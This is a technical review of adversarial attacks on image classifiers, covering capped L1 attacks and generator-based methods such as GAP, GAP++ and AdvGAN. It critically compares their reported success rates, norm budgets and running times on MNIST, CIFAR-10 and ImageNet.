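Shirian and colleagues tested three per-image attacks: L1 versions of Auto-PGD and FMN, and SLIDE, which at each step changes only the values with the largest gradients. For each attack and network they tried six caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. They then picked the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the success rate without a cap. Success rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. These are the CIFAR-10 results for two networks trained in the ordinary way, at B = 4:

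| Network | Attack | Selected cap | Success, no cap | Success, capped | Share retained | Fall in largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Auto-PGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 96.5% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 97.6% | 56% |
| ResNet-18 | FMN | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.3% | 96.2% | 73% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Auto-PGD | 8/255 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 88% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 89.3% | 88.1% | 98.6% | 48% |
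| WideResNet-28-10 | FMN | 16/255 | 96.4% | 95.0% | 98.5% | 67% |

The full experiment had 18 such settings, with two networks each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. It did not include MNIST or a generator-based attack. In all 18 settings the selected cap was 32/255 or tighter, and the median share of success retained was 97%. The selection rule already guaranteed at least 95%, so the tightness of the caps is a more important result than the 97%.

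A capped attack might appear less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and gave the uncapped attack that budget on the same image. For Auto-PGD on ResNet-18, the median largest change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it.

They also compared the effective number of changed values, ‖r‖₁²/‖r‖₂², which equals k when k values change by the same amount. Its median was 37 without the cap and 90 with it. The uncapped attack succeeded on 99.3% of these images, so two very different perturbations of the same L1 norm usually fooled the network equally well.

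The salt-and-pepper look of L1 attacks therefore comes partly from the L1 limit and partly from how the attacks search. A single norm limits the total change to an image or the largest change at any one pixel, but it does not determine the form of the perturbation.

The cap had to apply during the search, because clipping finished perturbations would have made the network look far more robust than it is. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, Shirian and colleagues also ran the uncapped attacks to the end and then clipped every change to 16/255. Auto-PGD's success rate was 46.7% after clipping, 45 points lower than when the cap applied throughout. FMN's was 3.8%, 88 points lower. FMN's rate probably fell more because the attack stops just past the decision boundary, so removing even a small part of its perturbation restores the original label.

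The shares retained depend on how strong each uncapped attack was. On one CIFAR-100 network, Auto-PGD succeeded slightly more often with a cap of 2/255 than without one (98.3% against 97.4%). Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some perturbations that fool the network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at B = 4, the L1 version of AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5%, compared with 96.2% for Auto-PGD and 95.7% for FMN. The reference for the CIFAR-10 rows was therefore two or three points too low, which is too little to change the main finding.

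Adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to the cap. Auto-PGD kept 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255 on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, but with none of the six caps on one trained against L-infinity attacks. The L-infinity-trained network may have learned to resist small changes spread over many values, and the cap pushes an L1 attack toward such changes. But SLIDE kept 95% of its success on the same network with a cap of 64/255, so the result also depends on the attack.

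## GAP and GAP++: generators with a fixed norm limit

Per-image attacks compute each perturbation from scratch. A generator-based attack does most of the computation in advance, by training a second neural network, the generator, on many images. This is a form of amortized optimization, in which a network learns to predict the solutions to many similar problems. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains that this can sometimes be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem separately. But a predicted perturbation may be worse than a computed one, and in the published figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 it appears to be much worse.

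### Training within a budget

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators under a hard norm limit and called their method GAP. They considered letting the generator output the whole attacked image, but chose to have it output only the perturbation, which gave them better control over the size. One training step works as follows:

1. The generator g takes an image x and outputs a raw perturbation r = g(x), with one number for each pixel value.
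2. The attacker multiplies r by min(1, ε/‖r‖). A perturbation with a norm above the budget ε shrinks to exactly ε, and a smaller one stays as it is.
3. The attacker adds the result to x and clips any value below 0 or above 1.
4. The classifier takes the attacked image and returns its class probabilities. From these the attacker computes a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to succeeding.
5. The gradient of that loss passes back through the classifier, the clipping and the scaling to the generator. The attacker updates the generator's weights and leaves the classifier's frozen.

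Once training ends, the attacker no longer needs the classifier and runs only the first three steps.

The attack scales every perturbation to fit the budget, so the limit holds on new images as well as training images. Some other generators replace this limit with a distance penalty in the loss. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *GAP++* that a penalty during training cannot guarantee that perturbations will meet a norm limit at test time.

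Scaling multiplies every value in the perturbation by the same factor, while the projection in PGD changes only the values that exceed the budget. Suppose that the L-infinity budget is 0.1 and the raw perturbation has the values 0.4, 0.1 and −0.05. Scaling multiplies them all by 0.25, which gives 0.1, 0.025 and −0.0125. PGD's projection would cut only the first value and give 0.1, 0.1 and −0.05. With scaling, one large value in the generator's output therefore shrinks all the others, and the generator uses its whole budget only if it learns to make every change about the same size.

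For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues tried two losses, which gave similar results. Minimizing the first lowers the classifier's probability for the true class, and minimizing the second raises the probability for the class to which the classifier originally gave the lowest probability. When they trained generators for universal perturbations, they also tried adding the loss from a discriminator, a separate network that scores whether an image looks real, but this made the results worse.

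Poursaeed and colleagues tested GAP on ImageNet and on street scenes, but not on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They define the fooling ratio as the share of images for which the classifier's answer changes. These are their untargeted results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a separate perturbation for each image:

| Classifier | 7/255 (0.027) | 10/255 (0.039) | 13/255 (0.051) |
|---|---|---|---|
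| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 at 10/255, the classifier gave the target label to 89.1% of images on average over ten randomly chosen targets. Poursaeed and colleagues' claim of high fooling rates with small perturbation norms is fair for Inception-v3.

### One generator for every target

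A GAP generator can target only one class, so an attacker would need eleven generators to cover all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 plus the untargeted attack. Mao and colleagues needed only one because they gave the generator the target label as a second input.

The generator shrinks the image, passes it through a series of residual blocks, and then enlarges the result to full size. It receives the target label after the residual blocks, so the earlier layers compute the same image features for every target, and only the later layers turn them into a perturbation for a specific target.

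For each training image, the loss adds up a cross-entropy term for each wrong class t and one untargeted term:

loss(x) = Σₜ H(x + r(x, t), t) + α H(x + r(x, 0), c)

Here r(x, t) is the scaled perturbation for target t, and c is the least likely class for the original image. H is low when the classifier gives the attacked image the label in H's second argument. In the untargeted term, a row of zeros replaces the label. Mao and colleagues set α to 1.

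They aim at the least likely class because the usual untargeted loss has to be maximised, so it does not combine with targeted losses, which have to be minimised. This substitute makes the task harder than necessary, because an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the image crosses the nearest boundary, and the least likely class will often lie behind a more distant one. Poursaeed and colleagues saw little difference between the two losses on ImageNet, so the effect may be small.

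Mao and colleagues also added an L0 limit, which keeps the k largest values of the raw perturbation and sets the rest to zero. Training took half an hour on two Tesla P100 graphics processors.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues trained three classifiers for each dataset and attacked each with FGSM, GAP and GAP++. They resized the MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each digit had 3,072 values instead of 784. This hardly affects an L-infinity budget, but it means the L2 and L0 figures can't be compared with other MNIST results. The table gives accuracy under untargeted attack at four L-infinity budgets.

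| Classifier | Attack | No attack | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | FGSM | 97.5% | 82.6% | 55.4% | 39.9% | 29.3% |
| | GAP | | 72.4% | 44.7% | 36.9% | 28.0% |
| | GAP++ | | 73.8% | 43.3% | 38.7% | 27.0% |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | FGSM | 99.4% | 85.7% | 62.1% | 43.9% | 30.0% |
| | GAP | | 76.8% | 58.3% | 40.5% | 30.7% |
| | GAP++ | | 75.1% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
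| MNIST, LeNet | FGSM | 99.2% | 94.3% | 85.1% | 68.3% | 43.1% |
| | GAP | | 85.2% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 46.1% |
| | GAP++ | | 82.7% | 68.5% | 55.4% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10, SENet18 | FGSM | 90.5% | 88.3% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 72.2% |
| | GAP | | 41.4% | 23.4% | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| | GAP++ | | 33.7% | 18.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | FGSM | 92.9% | 87.2% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 73.1% |
| | GAP | | 47.5% | 20.1% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
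| | GAP++ | | 44.3% | 18.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | FGSM | 89.3% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 82.1% | 73.5% |
| | GAP | | 47.2% | 21.1% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| | GAP++ | | 41.9% | 21.3% | 9.2% | 3.7% |

Over the correctly classified images, the fooling rate for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 0.05 is (92.9 − 44.3)/92.9, or 52%, assuming that the attack corrects no earlier mistakes. If it did, the true fooling rate would be higher, but it could not exceed 60% here, because the classifier had only 7.1% of the images wrong to begin with. These are the converted rates for GAP++:

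| Classifier | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 24% | 56% | 60% | 72% |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 24% | 43% | 63% | 71% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 17% | 31% | 44% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, SENet18 | 63% | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 52% | 81% | 91% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 53% | 76% | 90% | 96% |

Over the 24 combinations of classifier and budget, accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower under GAP++ than under GAP. GAP++ did worse than GAP in six combinations and tied in one. Nearly half of its total advantage came from a single classifier, SENet18. The average difference in fooling rate is about 2 points, at the bottom of the 2–3% that Mao and colleagues claim. They suggest that training on targeted attacks improves the untargeted one. But they don't report how much the results vary between training runs, and a difference this small could easily come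 from that variation. The figures do support the more modest claim that one generator can replace eleven without losing untargeted strength.

On MNIST, LeNet was the hardest of the three classifiers to fool. Mao and colleagues suggest that the fully connected network is more vulnerable because it underfits the data, and ResNet18 because it may overfit. The overfitting explanation is doubtful, since ResNet18 had the best accuracy of the three on unaltered test images.

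### How small the norms are

Mao and colleagues also claim high fooling rates with small perturbation norms. On the 0-to-1 scale, their budgets range from 0.05 (12.75/255) to 0.2 (51/255), whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255. The two largest budgets exceed 0.1, the size at which participants in a study by Sharif and colleagues already labelled ordinary adversarial CIFAR-10 images less accurately. GAP++ reaches fooling rates of 96–100% at 0.2, but Carlini and colleagues found that noise of that size makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. On MNIST, all four budgets are below the usual 0.3, but the fooling rates are not high, with at most 72% at 0.2.

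Mao and colleagues do not say which pixel scale their budgets refer to. If they scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, as is often done for image generators, each budget would be half as large on the 0-to-1 scale, and 0.05 would become 6.4/255. If they divided the values by their standard deviation, roughly 0.25 on CIFAR-10, 0.05 would become about 3/255. Even at the smallest of these converted budgets, per-image attacks had far higher fooling rates on other classifiers.

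*Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) provides the closest comparison. It reports attacks on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with 92.76% accuracy, almost the same as that of the ResNet18 used by Mao and colleagues. Ten-step BIM with a perturbation limit of 3/255 (about 0.012) left only 0.5% of the correctly classified images with the right label. GAP++ left 48% with a limit of 0.05.

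The mean distances from the FAB experiment support the same conclusion. On ordinarily trained networks, Croce and Hein found mean L-infinity distances of 0.066 on MNIST and 0.006 on CIFAR-10. A norm limit of 0.05 is about eight times the mean distance on CIFAR-10, yet GAP++ left 34–44% accuracy at that limit, while FAB left 5.4% at 3/255. On MNIST, FAB left 2.4% accuracy at 0.11, whereas GAP++ left 43–69% at 0.1 and 27–41% at 0.2. The results are similar only at 0.05 on MNIST, where GAP++ left 74–83% accuracy and FAB left 76%.

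Croce and Hein attacked different networks, a convolutional one on MNIST and one with eight convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, so the classifiers could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Balda and colleagues tested LeNet-5, which belongs to the same family as Mao and colleagues' LeNet and has almost the same accuracy. DeepFool fooled LeNet-5 on more than 99% of correctly classified digits at a budget of 0.164, while GAP++ fooled Mao and colleagues' LeNet on 59% at 0.2.

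### The choice of baselines

Mao and colleagues left out iterative attacks such as Carlini-Wagner to keep the comparison fair. They argue that these attacks query the classifier many times and are too slow to be practical. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing attacks that must run quickly. But judging whether a fooling rate is high for its norm requires comparing it with the best attack at that norm. Iterative attacks also need not be slow, as the ten-step BIM above computes only ten times as many gradients as FGSM.

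The remaining baseline, FGSM, looks far too weak on CIFAR-10. At 0.05 it left Mao and colleagues' ResNet18 with 87.2% accuracy, so it fooled about 6% of the correctly classified images. In *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, FGSM fooled 82.8% at 3/255, less than a quarter of that perturbation size. Dong and colleagues found that FGSM needed a median change of 0.005 on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. At 0.2, Mao and colleagues' ResNet18 kept 73.1% accuracy, whereas *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (2024) reports that two of three fine-tuned ResNets kept less than 15% on CIFAR images and the third kept 37.6%.

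Mao and colleagues attribute FGSM's weak result to its reliance on a linear approximation. This does make FGSM worse than iterative attacks, but it cannot explain why their FGSM did so much worse than other people's. A different pixel scale cannot fully explain the difference either. Even if 0.05 meant about 3/255, their classifier would have kept about five times as much accuracy as the similar network in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*.

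GAP++ beat FGSM by 43 to 55 points at 0.05 on CIFAR-10, but most of that margin probably comes from the FGSM baseline, which looks faulty. FGSM takes only a single gradient step, yet it reached 82.8% at 3/255 elsewhere, compared with 52% for GAP++ at 0.05.

The FGSM baseline on MNIST is less suspicious. Madry and colleagues report that FGSM left their undefended MNIST network with 6.4% accuracy at 0.3, and the 29–43% that Mao and colleagues report at 0.2 could fit a similar curve. The generators' lead over FGSM is also much smaller on MNIST. For GAP++ it averages about 10 points at 0.05 and about 2 at 0.2, where GAP did slightly worse than FGSM on two of the three classifiers.

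### Targeted attacks on MNIST

Mao and colleagues tested targeted attacks on MNIST with a budget of 0.2 and five target classes. They trained a separate GAP generator for each target, but only one GAP++ generator for all five. The last column is the average over the five targets, with each GAP generator scored on its own target.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average targeted success |
|---|---|---|
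| FGSM | 93.4% | 11.1% |
| GAP, five generators | 75.3–77.7% | 12.2% |
| GAP++, one generator | 50.5% | 12.5% |

GAP++ caused many more classification errors than GAP, but its targeted success rate was barely higher. The classifier mislabeled about half of the digits, and roughly three quarters of those errors were labels other than the target. Mao and colleagues call the performance superior to that of single-target generators, but the improvement was mostly in the overall error rate. On ImageNet, GAP reached 89.1% targeted success with a fifth of the perturbation limit, though against a different classifier.

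It is also unclear which digits count as successes. FGSM's 11.1% success rate cannot consist only of errors, because the classifier was wrong on only 6.6% of digits. The figure makes sense if it includes digits that already belong to the target class, which are about a tenth of MNIST, but in that case FGSM moved almost no other digits into that class. Each GAP generator, however, scored only 1–2% on the four targets it was not trained for. If digits already in those classes had counted, the scores would have been around 7%, because the classifier still labelled three quarters of the digits correctly. The rows therefore appear to count successes differently, and differences of one percentage point between them mean little.

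### Why the L2 and L0 limits did worse

Mao and colleagues found that targeted attacks on ResNet18 worked much better under an L-infinity limit than under an L2 or L0 limit on both datasets. They suggest that under L-infinity the generator only has to learn the pattern of the perturbation, whereas under L2 or L0 it must also pick the right sizes from a wide range, and training gets stuck in poor solutions.

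The exact formula for linear classifiers supports this, since only the sign of each change varies under L-infinity, while the relative sizes also matter under L2. Under L0, the generator must find the few positions where a change has the most effect. Keeping only the k largest values makes this harder to learn. The loss has no gradient for the values set to zero, so the generator gets no direct signal that a different position would have been better.

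For L2, however, the comparison may be unfair. Mao and colleagues match the norms by a quantity they call total variation, and treat an L-infinity limit of 20, an L2 limit of 25 and an L0 limit of 160 as equivalent. An L-infinity limit of 20 only makes sense for pixel values from 0 to 255, and equals 0.078 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the L2 limit is converted the same way, it is 0.098, less than half of FAB's mean L2 distance of 0.21 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The L-infinity limit allows an L2 norm of up to 4.3, about 44 times the L2 limit. At an L2 budget of 0.1, even FAB left its ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 68.4% accuracy, so a generator could not be expected to do well.

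The L0 limit is looser, allowing large changes to 160 of the 3,072 values (about 5%), so the poor result is more likely due to the difficulty of training. Generators can work under L2 limits, though. Poursaeed and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 93.9% of ImageNet images with an L2-limited universal perturbation.

### The gap to the best per-image attack

No generator can fool more images than the best possible per-image attack with the same norm limit ε. Every perturbation the generator outputs has norm at most ε, so an ideal per-image search would include it and fool every image the generator fools. Real per-image attacks are approximations, and a generator can beat a weak one.

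A generator falls short of the ideal because it uses the same weights for every image, training may stop before it finds the best weights, and the perturbations may work less well on new images than on the training set. The generator also has to predict the right direction from the pixels alone and cannot correct it afterwards, whereas PGD computes the gradient at the image it is attacking and again after every step.

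A generator that moves some values in the wrong direction can need a much larger budget to fool the linear classifier. Suppose the 3,072 weights are of equal size, and the generator moves three quarters of the values in the right direction and one quarter in the wrong one. The wrong moves cancel a third of the right ones, so the score shifts by only half as much as it could, and the generator needs twice the minimum budget. If it gets a share q of the directions right, it needs 1/(2q − 1) times the minimum, which is five times as much when q is 60%.

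Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, state a theorem about this gap. Their work concerns time series, such as sensor readings, but the theorem is general. Let δ* be the best perturbation for an input x, and let ℓ be the classifier's loss, which the attacker wants to raise. According to the theorem, the average shortfall satisfies

average of [ℓ(x + δ*) − ℓ(x + g(x))] ≤ (L/2) η² + s²/(2μ).

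The first term comes from the generator's limited capacity. L measures how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and η is the largest distance between δ* and the output of the best generator of that design. The second term comes from imperfect training. s is the size of the training gradient when training ends, and μ is a constant that links a small gradient to a nearly optimal result.

The printed proof does not establish the first term. It uses smoothness to show that the generator's loss cannot be much higher than the best loss, but the theorem requires that it cannot be much lower. For example, let the perturbation δ be a single number, the loss 2δ and the budget 1. The best perturbation is then 1, with a loss of 2. The gradient is constant, so L is 0. If the best available generator outputs 0.9, its loss falls short by 0.2, but the bound with perfect training is 0.

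Adding Gη, where G is the largest gradient of the loss at a best perturbation, corrects the first term. In the example, Gη is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, the missing amount. Halving the generator's error would cut the original first term to a quarter, but it may only halve the corrected one.

The theorem also assumes that a large enough generator can get arbitrarily close to the best perturbation for every input. This is doubtful where the best perturbation changes abruptly, for example when a slight change in the input makes a different class the nearest. A continuous network cannot closely approximate such a change. Even a correct bound on the loss would not give a fooling rate, since a small average shortfall could leave many inputs just short of the decision boundary.

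Baronov and colleagues tested three classifiers on each of three two-class datasets. They compared FGSM and iFGSM, which is BIM with ten steps, with single-pass and multi-pass generators. Averaged over the nine cases, FGSM changed 48% of predictions, the single-pass generator 71%, the multi-pass generator 74% and iFGSM 80%. These averages favour the generators because the published figures give the best result among several generator designs.

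In three of the nine cases, a generator beat iFGSM. In one of these, iFGSM changed only 11% of predictions while FGSM changed 36%, so the iterative search had clearly gone wrong.

Baronov and colleagues also trained generators to copy iFGSM's perturbations. Once those perturbations are available, this training doesn't need the classifier's gradient. They describe iFGSM's fooling rate as a hard upper limit for these generators, but that holds only for a perfect copy, and they report that one design did better than iFGSM on two classifiers.

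### What the speed buys

Poursaeed and colleagues found that a targeted GAP attack takes 0.28 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph on a Titan Xp graphics processor and 4.8 milliseconds on an older Tesla K40. They report that the Carlini-Wagner attack can take several minutes per image. GAP's advantage matters most when the input changes constantly, as in live video, or when the attacker has no access to the classifier at the time of the attack.

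The attacker still needs access to the target classifier while training the generator, or else a substitute whose errors carry over to the target. Mao and colleagues concede that GAP++ is weak at this kind of transfer, so each new classifier may need a new generator.

On small images, a generator's speed makes up for its training time only after many attacks. Croce and Hein's PGD runs on CIFAR-10 took 31,900 seconds for 75 million steps, or about 0.43 milliseconds per step for each image. At that rate, a ten-step attack takes about 4 milliseconds per image and covers all 10,000 test images in under a minute. In the half hour that GAP++ needs for training, PGD could attack about 400,000 images. This estimate is rough because the hardware and networks differ, but a generator's speed seems to be of little use for measuring robustness on a test set of this size.

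## AdvGAN and AI-GAN: generators trained against a discriminator

GAP and GAP++ rescale every perturbation to fit the budget. Other generators are trained with a loss that rises with the size of the perturbation, which discourages large changes but sets no strict limit. AdvGAN, the best known of these attacks, adds a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell attacked images from real ones. On undefended classifiers at the usual budgets, AdvGAN and a later variant, AI-GAN, have targeted success rates of about 95% or more, so the poor results of GAP++ on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not typical of generators.

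### Distance as a price

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks that take an image x and output a complete attacked image x′. Training an Adversarial Transformation Network, or ATN, means minimising

β · L2(x′, x) + L2(f(x′), q)

over the training images. Here f(x′) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, q is the list the attacker wants, and β sets the price of distance. To make q, the attacker takes the classifier's output for the original image, raises the target class to 1.5 times the highest probability, and rescales the list to add up to 1. Suppose the classifier gives an image 80% for three, 15% for eight and 5% for seven, and the target is seven. The seven rises to 120%, and rescaling gives 56% for seven, 37% for three and 7% for eight. The original answer stays in second place, which should require a smaller change to the image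 than demanding 100% for seven.

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained ten ATNs for each setting, one per target digit. The table gives average targeted success, excluding images that the classifier already assigned to the target.

| Design of the ATN | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, fully connected output | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
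| Convolutional throughout | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Cutting β to a tenth raised success by 25 to 27 points, and the attacked digits looked less like the originals. These results cannot be plotted on a robustness-perturbation curve, because the same β can produce different perturbation sizes on different images and classifiers, and Baluja and Fischer give no norms for MNIST.

Another of their experiments shows that a success rate can be misleading when the size of the perturbation isn't measured. They passed 1,000 digits through ten ATNs separately, and all ten attacks succeeded on 283 of them. When they chained the ATNs, so that each one altered the output of the one before, all ten succeeded on 741. But each step faded the original digit a little further, and by the ninth most images were severely degraded and usually unrecognisable.

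### The three parts of AdvGAN's loss

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, kept the price on distance and added the discriminator. Their generator G outputs a perturbation G(x), and the attacked image is x + G(x). The generator's loss has three terms:

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

The classifier loss, L_adv, is the Carlini-Wagner loss for a target class t, max(highest score of any other class − score of t, 0). If the highest score among the other classes is 7 and the target scores 4, the loss is 3. The loss is zero once the target's score matches the highest other score, and raising the target's score further doesn't change it.

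The discriminator D outputs a number near 1 for images it takes to be real and near 0 for images it takes to be attacked. Xiao and colleagues trained it with a squared loss. Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, who reuse AdvGAN's losses, write the generator's part as

L_GAN = ½ (D(x + G(x)) − 1)².

An attacked image that the discriminator scores at 0.2 adds 0.32 to the generator's loss, and one scored at 0.9 adds only 0.005. The discriminator is trained at the same time to give attacked images low scores, so the patterns that mark an image as attacked add more to the generator's loss as training continues.

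The hinge penalty, L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), is zero for any perturbation with an L2 norm up to c. Above c it grows by one for each extra unit of norm.

All three terms are averages over the training images. After training, the attacker needs neither the discriminator nor the classifier. Xiao and colleagues call this the semi-white-box setting because the attacker uses the classifier's gradients only during training.

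### Why the penalty is not a limit

The other two loss terms can easily outweigh the hinge penalty. Xie and colleagues found that β = 0.01 worked best in their version. With that β, if the target class trails by a score of 1 after a perturbation of L2 norm 1 but leads after one of norm 3, the longer perturbation adds at most 0.02 to the weighted penalty and takes 1 off the classifier loss. Training therefore favours the longer perturbation, whatever the value of c.

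Even a perfect average on the training images would not guarantee that the generator stays within the perturbation limit on a new image. A small L2 norm also does not imply a small L-infinity norm.

Xiao and colleagues report all their results under an L-infinity bound of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but they do not describe how they enforce it. For their own generators and their version of AdvGAN, Xie and colleagues clip every value of G(x) to the range from −ε to ε, add the result to the image, and clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. PGD uses the same projection, which, unlike GAP's scaling, leaves values within the limit unchanged.

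Once a perturbation value passes the clipping limit, a small change to it no longer affects the attacked image, so the classifier loss has no gradient for that value. The hinge penalty applies before clipping and still pulls the value back, so it may help training even though clipping enforces the limit.

An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows how far the raw outputs can exceed the limit. They trained a generator on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10/255 (0.039) and tested it with a limit of 15/255 (0.059). They report the size of the finished perturbations as PSNR, a logarithmic measure of the average squared change, which converts to a root-mean-square change of 10^(−PSNR/20) per pixel value. Against the classifier VGG16, the PSNR was 27.19, or a root-mean-square change of about 0.044. This is larger than the maximum change allowed in training, so many of the raw values must already have exceeded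 that limit.

### Success on undefended classifiers

The table gives the success rates that Xiao and colleagues published for AdvGAN at the two budgets. They do not define the rate, but they focus on targeted attacks, so success presumably means that the classifier gave the target label.

| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Semi-white-box | Black-box, dynamic | Black-box, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
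| MNIST, model A | 99.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 30.7% |
| MNIST, model B | 99.2% | 97.1% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 99.1% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

AdvGAN's semi-white-box rates are far above those of GAP++, which fooled only 52–63% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, even with a larger budget of 0.05 and no need to produce a particular label. But these rates don't show that AdvGAN finds small perturbations, because the budgets are large enough for untargeted per-image attacks, which have an easier task, to fool almost every image on undefended networks. Xiao and colleagues tested one budget per dataset, so their results don't show where AdvGAN starts to fail.

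In the black-box setting, the attacker first trains a substitute network to copy the classifier's outputs, then trains the generator against the substitute. With static distillation, the attacker trains the substitute only on ordinary images. With dynamic distillation, the attacker alternates between training the generator and training the substitute on the real classifier's outputs for the generator's attacked images. Dynamic distillation is much better on CIFAR-10, where a substitute that agrees with the classifier on ordinary photographs evidently predicts its behaviour on attacked ones poorly. Static distillation did best on model C, probably because the substitute had model C's architecture.

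Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the loss on MNIST at 0.3. With only the classifier loss and a plain L2 penalty, which resembles the loss of Baluja and Fischer, the attack succeeded 86.2% of the time. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

The last gain is odd because, with ideal training, adding a realism requirement cannot raise the best success rate possible within a fixed L-infinity budget. Either the discriminator must have made training easier, or the settings must have suited the full loss better. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Giving the classifier loss more weight raised the success rate, while the discriminator and the hinge kept the images closer to the originals. The evidence that a discriminator improves fooling rates is therefore weak, though a discriminator may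 well improve how the images look.

### Measured running times

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN takes less than 0.01 seconds to attack 1,000 images, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. AdvGAN is over a million times faster than the optimisation attack, but that attack is an extremely slow baseline. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) repeats these times and adds 0.7 seconds for PGD, presumably also for 1,000 images, which would make AdvGAN at least 70 times faster than PGD.

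Xie and colleagues timed attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images against DenseNet121. AdvGAN took 0.12 seconds, FGSM 2.60 and ten-step BIM 17.10. These times exclude the generator's training, which ran for 150 passes over the 50,000 training images and used one classifier gradient per image per pass, or 7.5 million in total. BIM needs 100,000 gradients to attack the whole test set, so it could attack the set 75 times with the number used to train the generator.

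### Defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on adversarially trained classifiers. They generated adversarial images against the undefended version of each network, then tested the defended version on them. They call this a weaker threat model, in which the attacker does not know about the defence. The results measure how well adversarial images transfer from one network to another, not the defended network's accuracy under a white-box attack.

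They used three kinds of adversarial training. The table gives success rates against the kind Madry and colleagues developed, which trains the model on adversarial examples from iterative attacks.

| Classifier | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
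| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

Across all three kinds of training, AdvGAN had the highest rate in 14 of 15 cases. Xiao and colleagues suggest that its images still fool defended networks because they look more like real ones. A simpler possible explanation for its lead over Carlini-Wagner is that they ran that attack with κ = 0, which requires no margin. Carlini-Wagner images therefore tend to sit just past the undefended network's boundary, and a defended network has a different boundary. A generator does not shrink each perturbation to the minimum, so more of its images should end up well past the boundary.

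The networks may also have misclassified some of the CIFAR-10 images without any attack. All three attacks succeeded most often against iterative training on both CIFAR-10 networks, although it is usually the strongest of the three defences. Networks trained this way make more errors on unaltered photographs.

### The MNIST Challenge

In June 2017 Madry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack an MNIST network that they had adversarially trained at a budget of 0.3. Under the rules in *mnist challenge* (2017), entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test digits. A script checked that every pixel was between 0 and 1 and within 0.3 of its original value, so the organisers did not have to trust entrants to keep to the limit. The organisers published the training code, the architecture and two public networks, one adversarially trained like the contest network and one trained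 normally. They kept the contest network's weights secret until October 2017, and then ran a second ranking for white-box attacks.

AdvGAN placed first in the black-box ranking by reducing the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%. The 88.93% that Xiao and colleagues report for the semi-white-box setting is for the adversarially trained public network, whose weights differ from the secret network's.

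| Attack | Network | Access | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Public | White-box | 95.23% |
| PGD | Public | White-box | 93.66% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Public | White-box | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | Public | Semi-white-box | 88.93% |
| PGD, made on three similar networks | Secret | Black-box | 93.54% |
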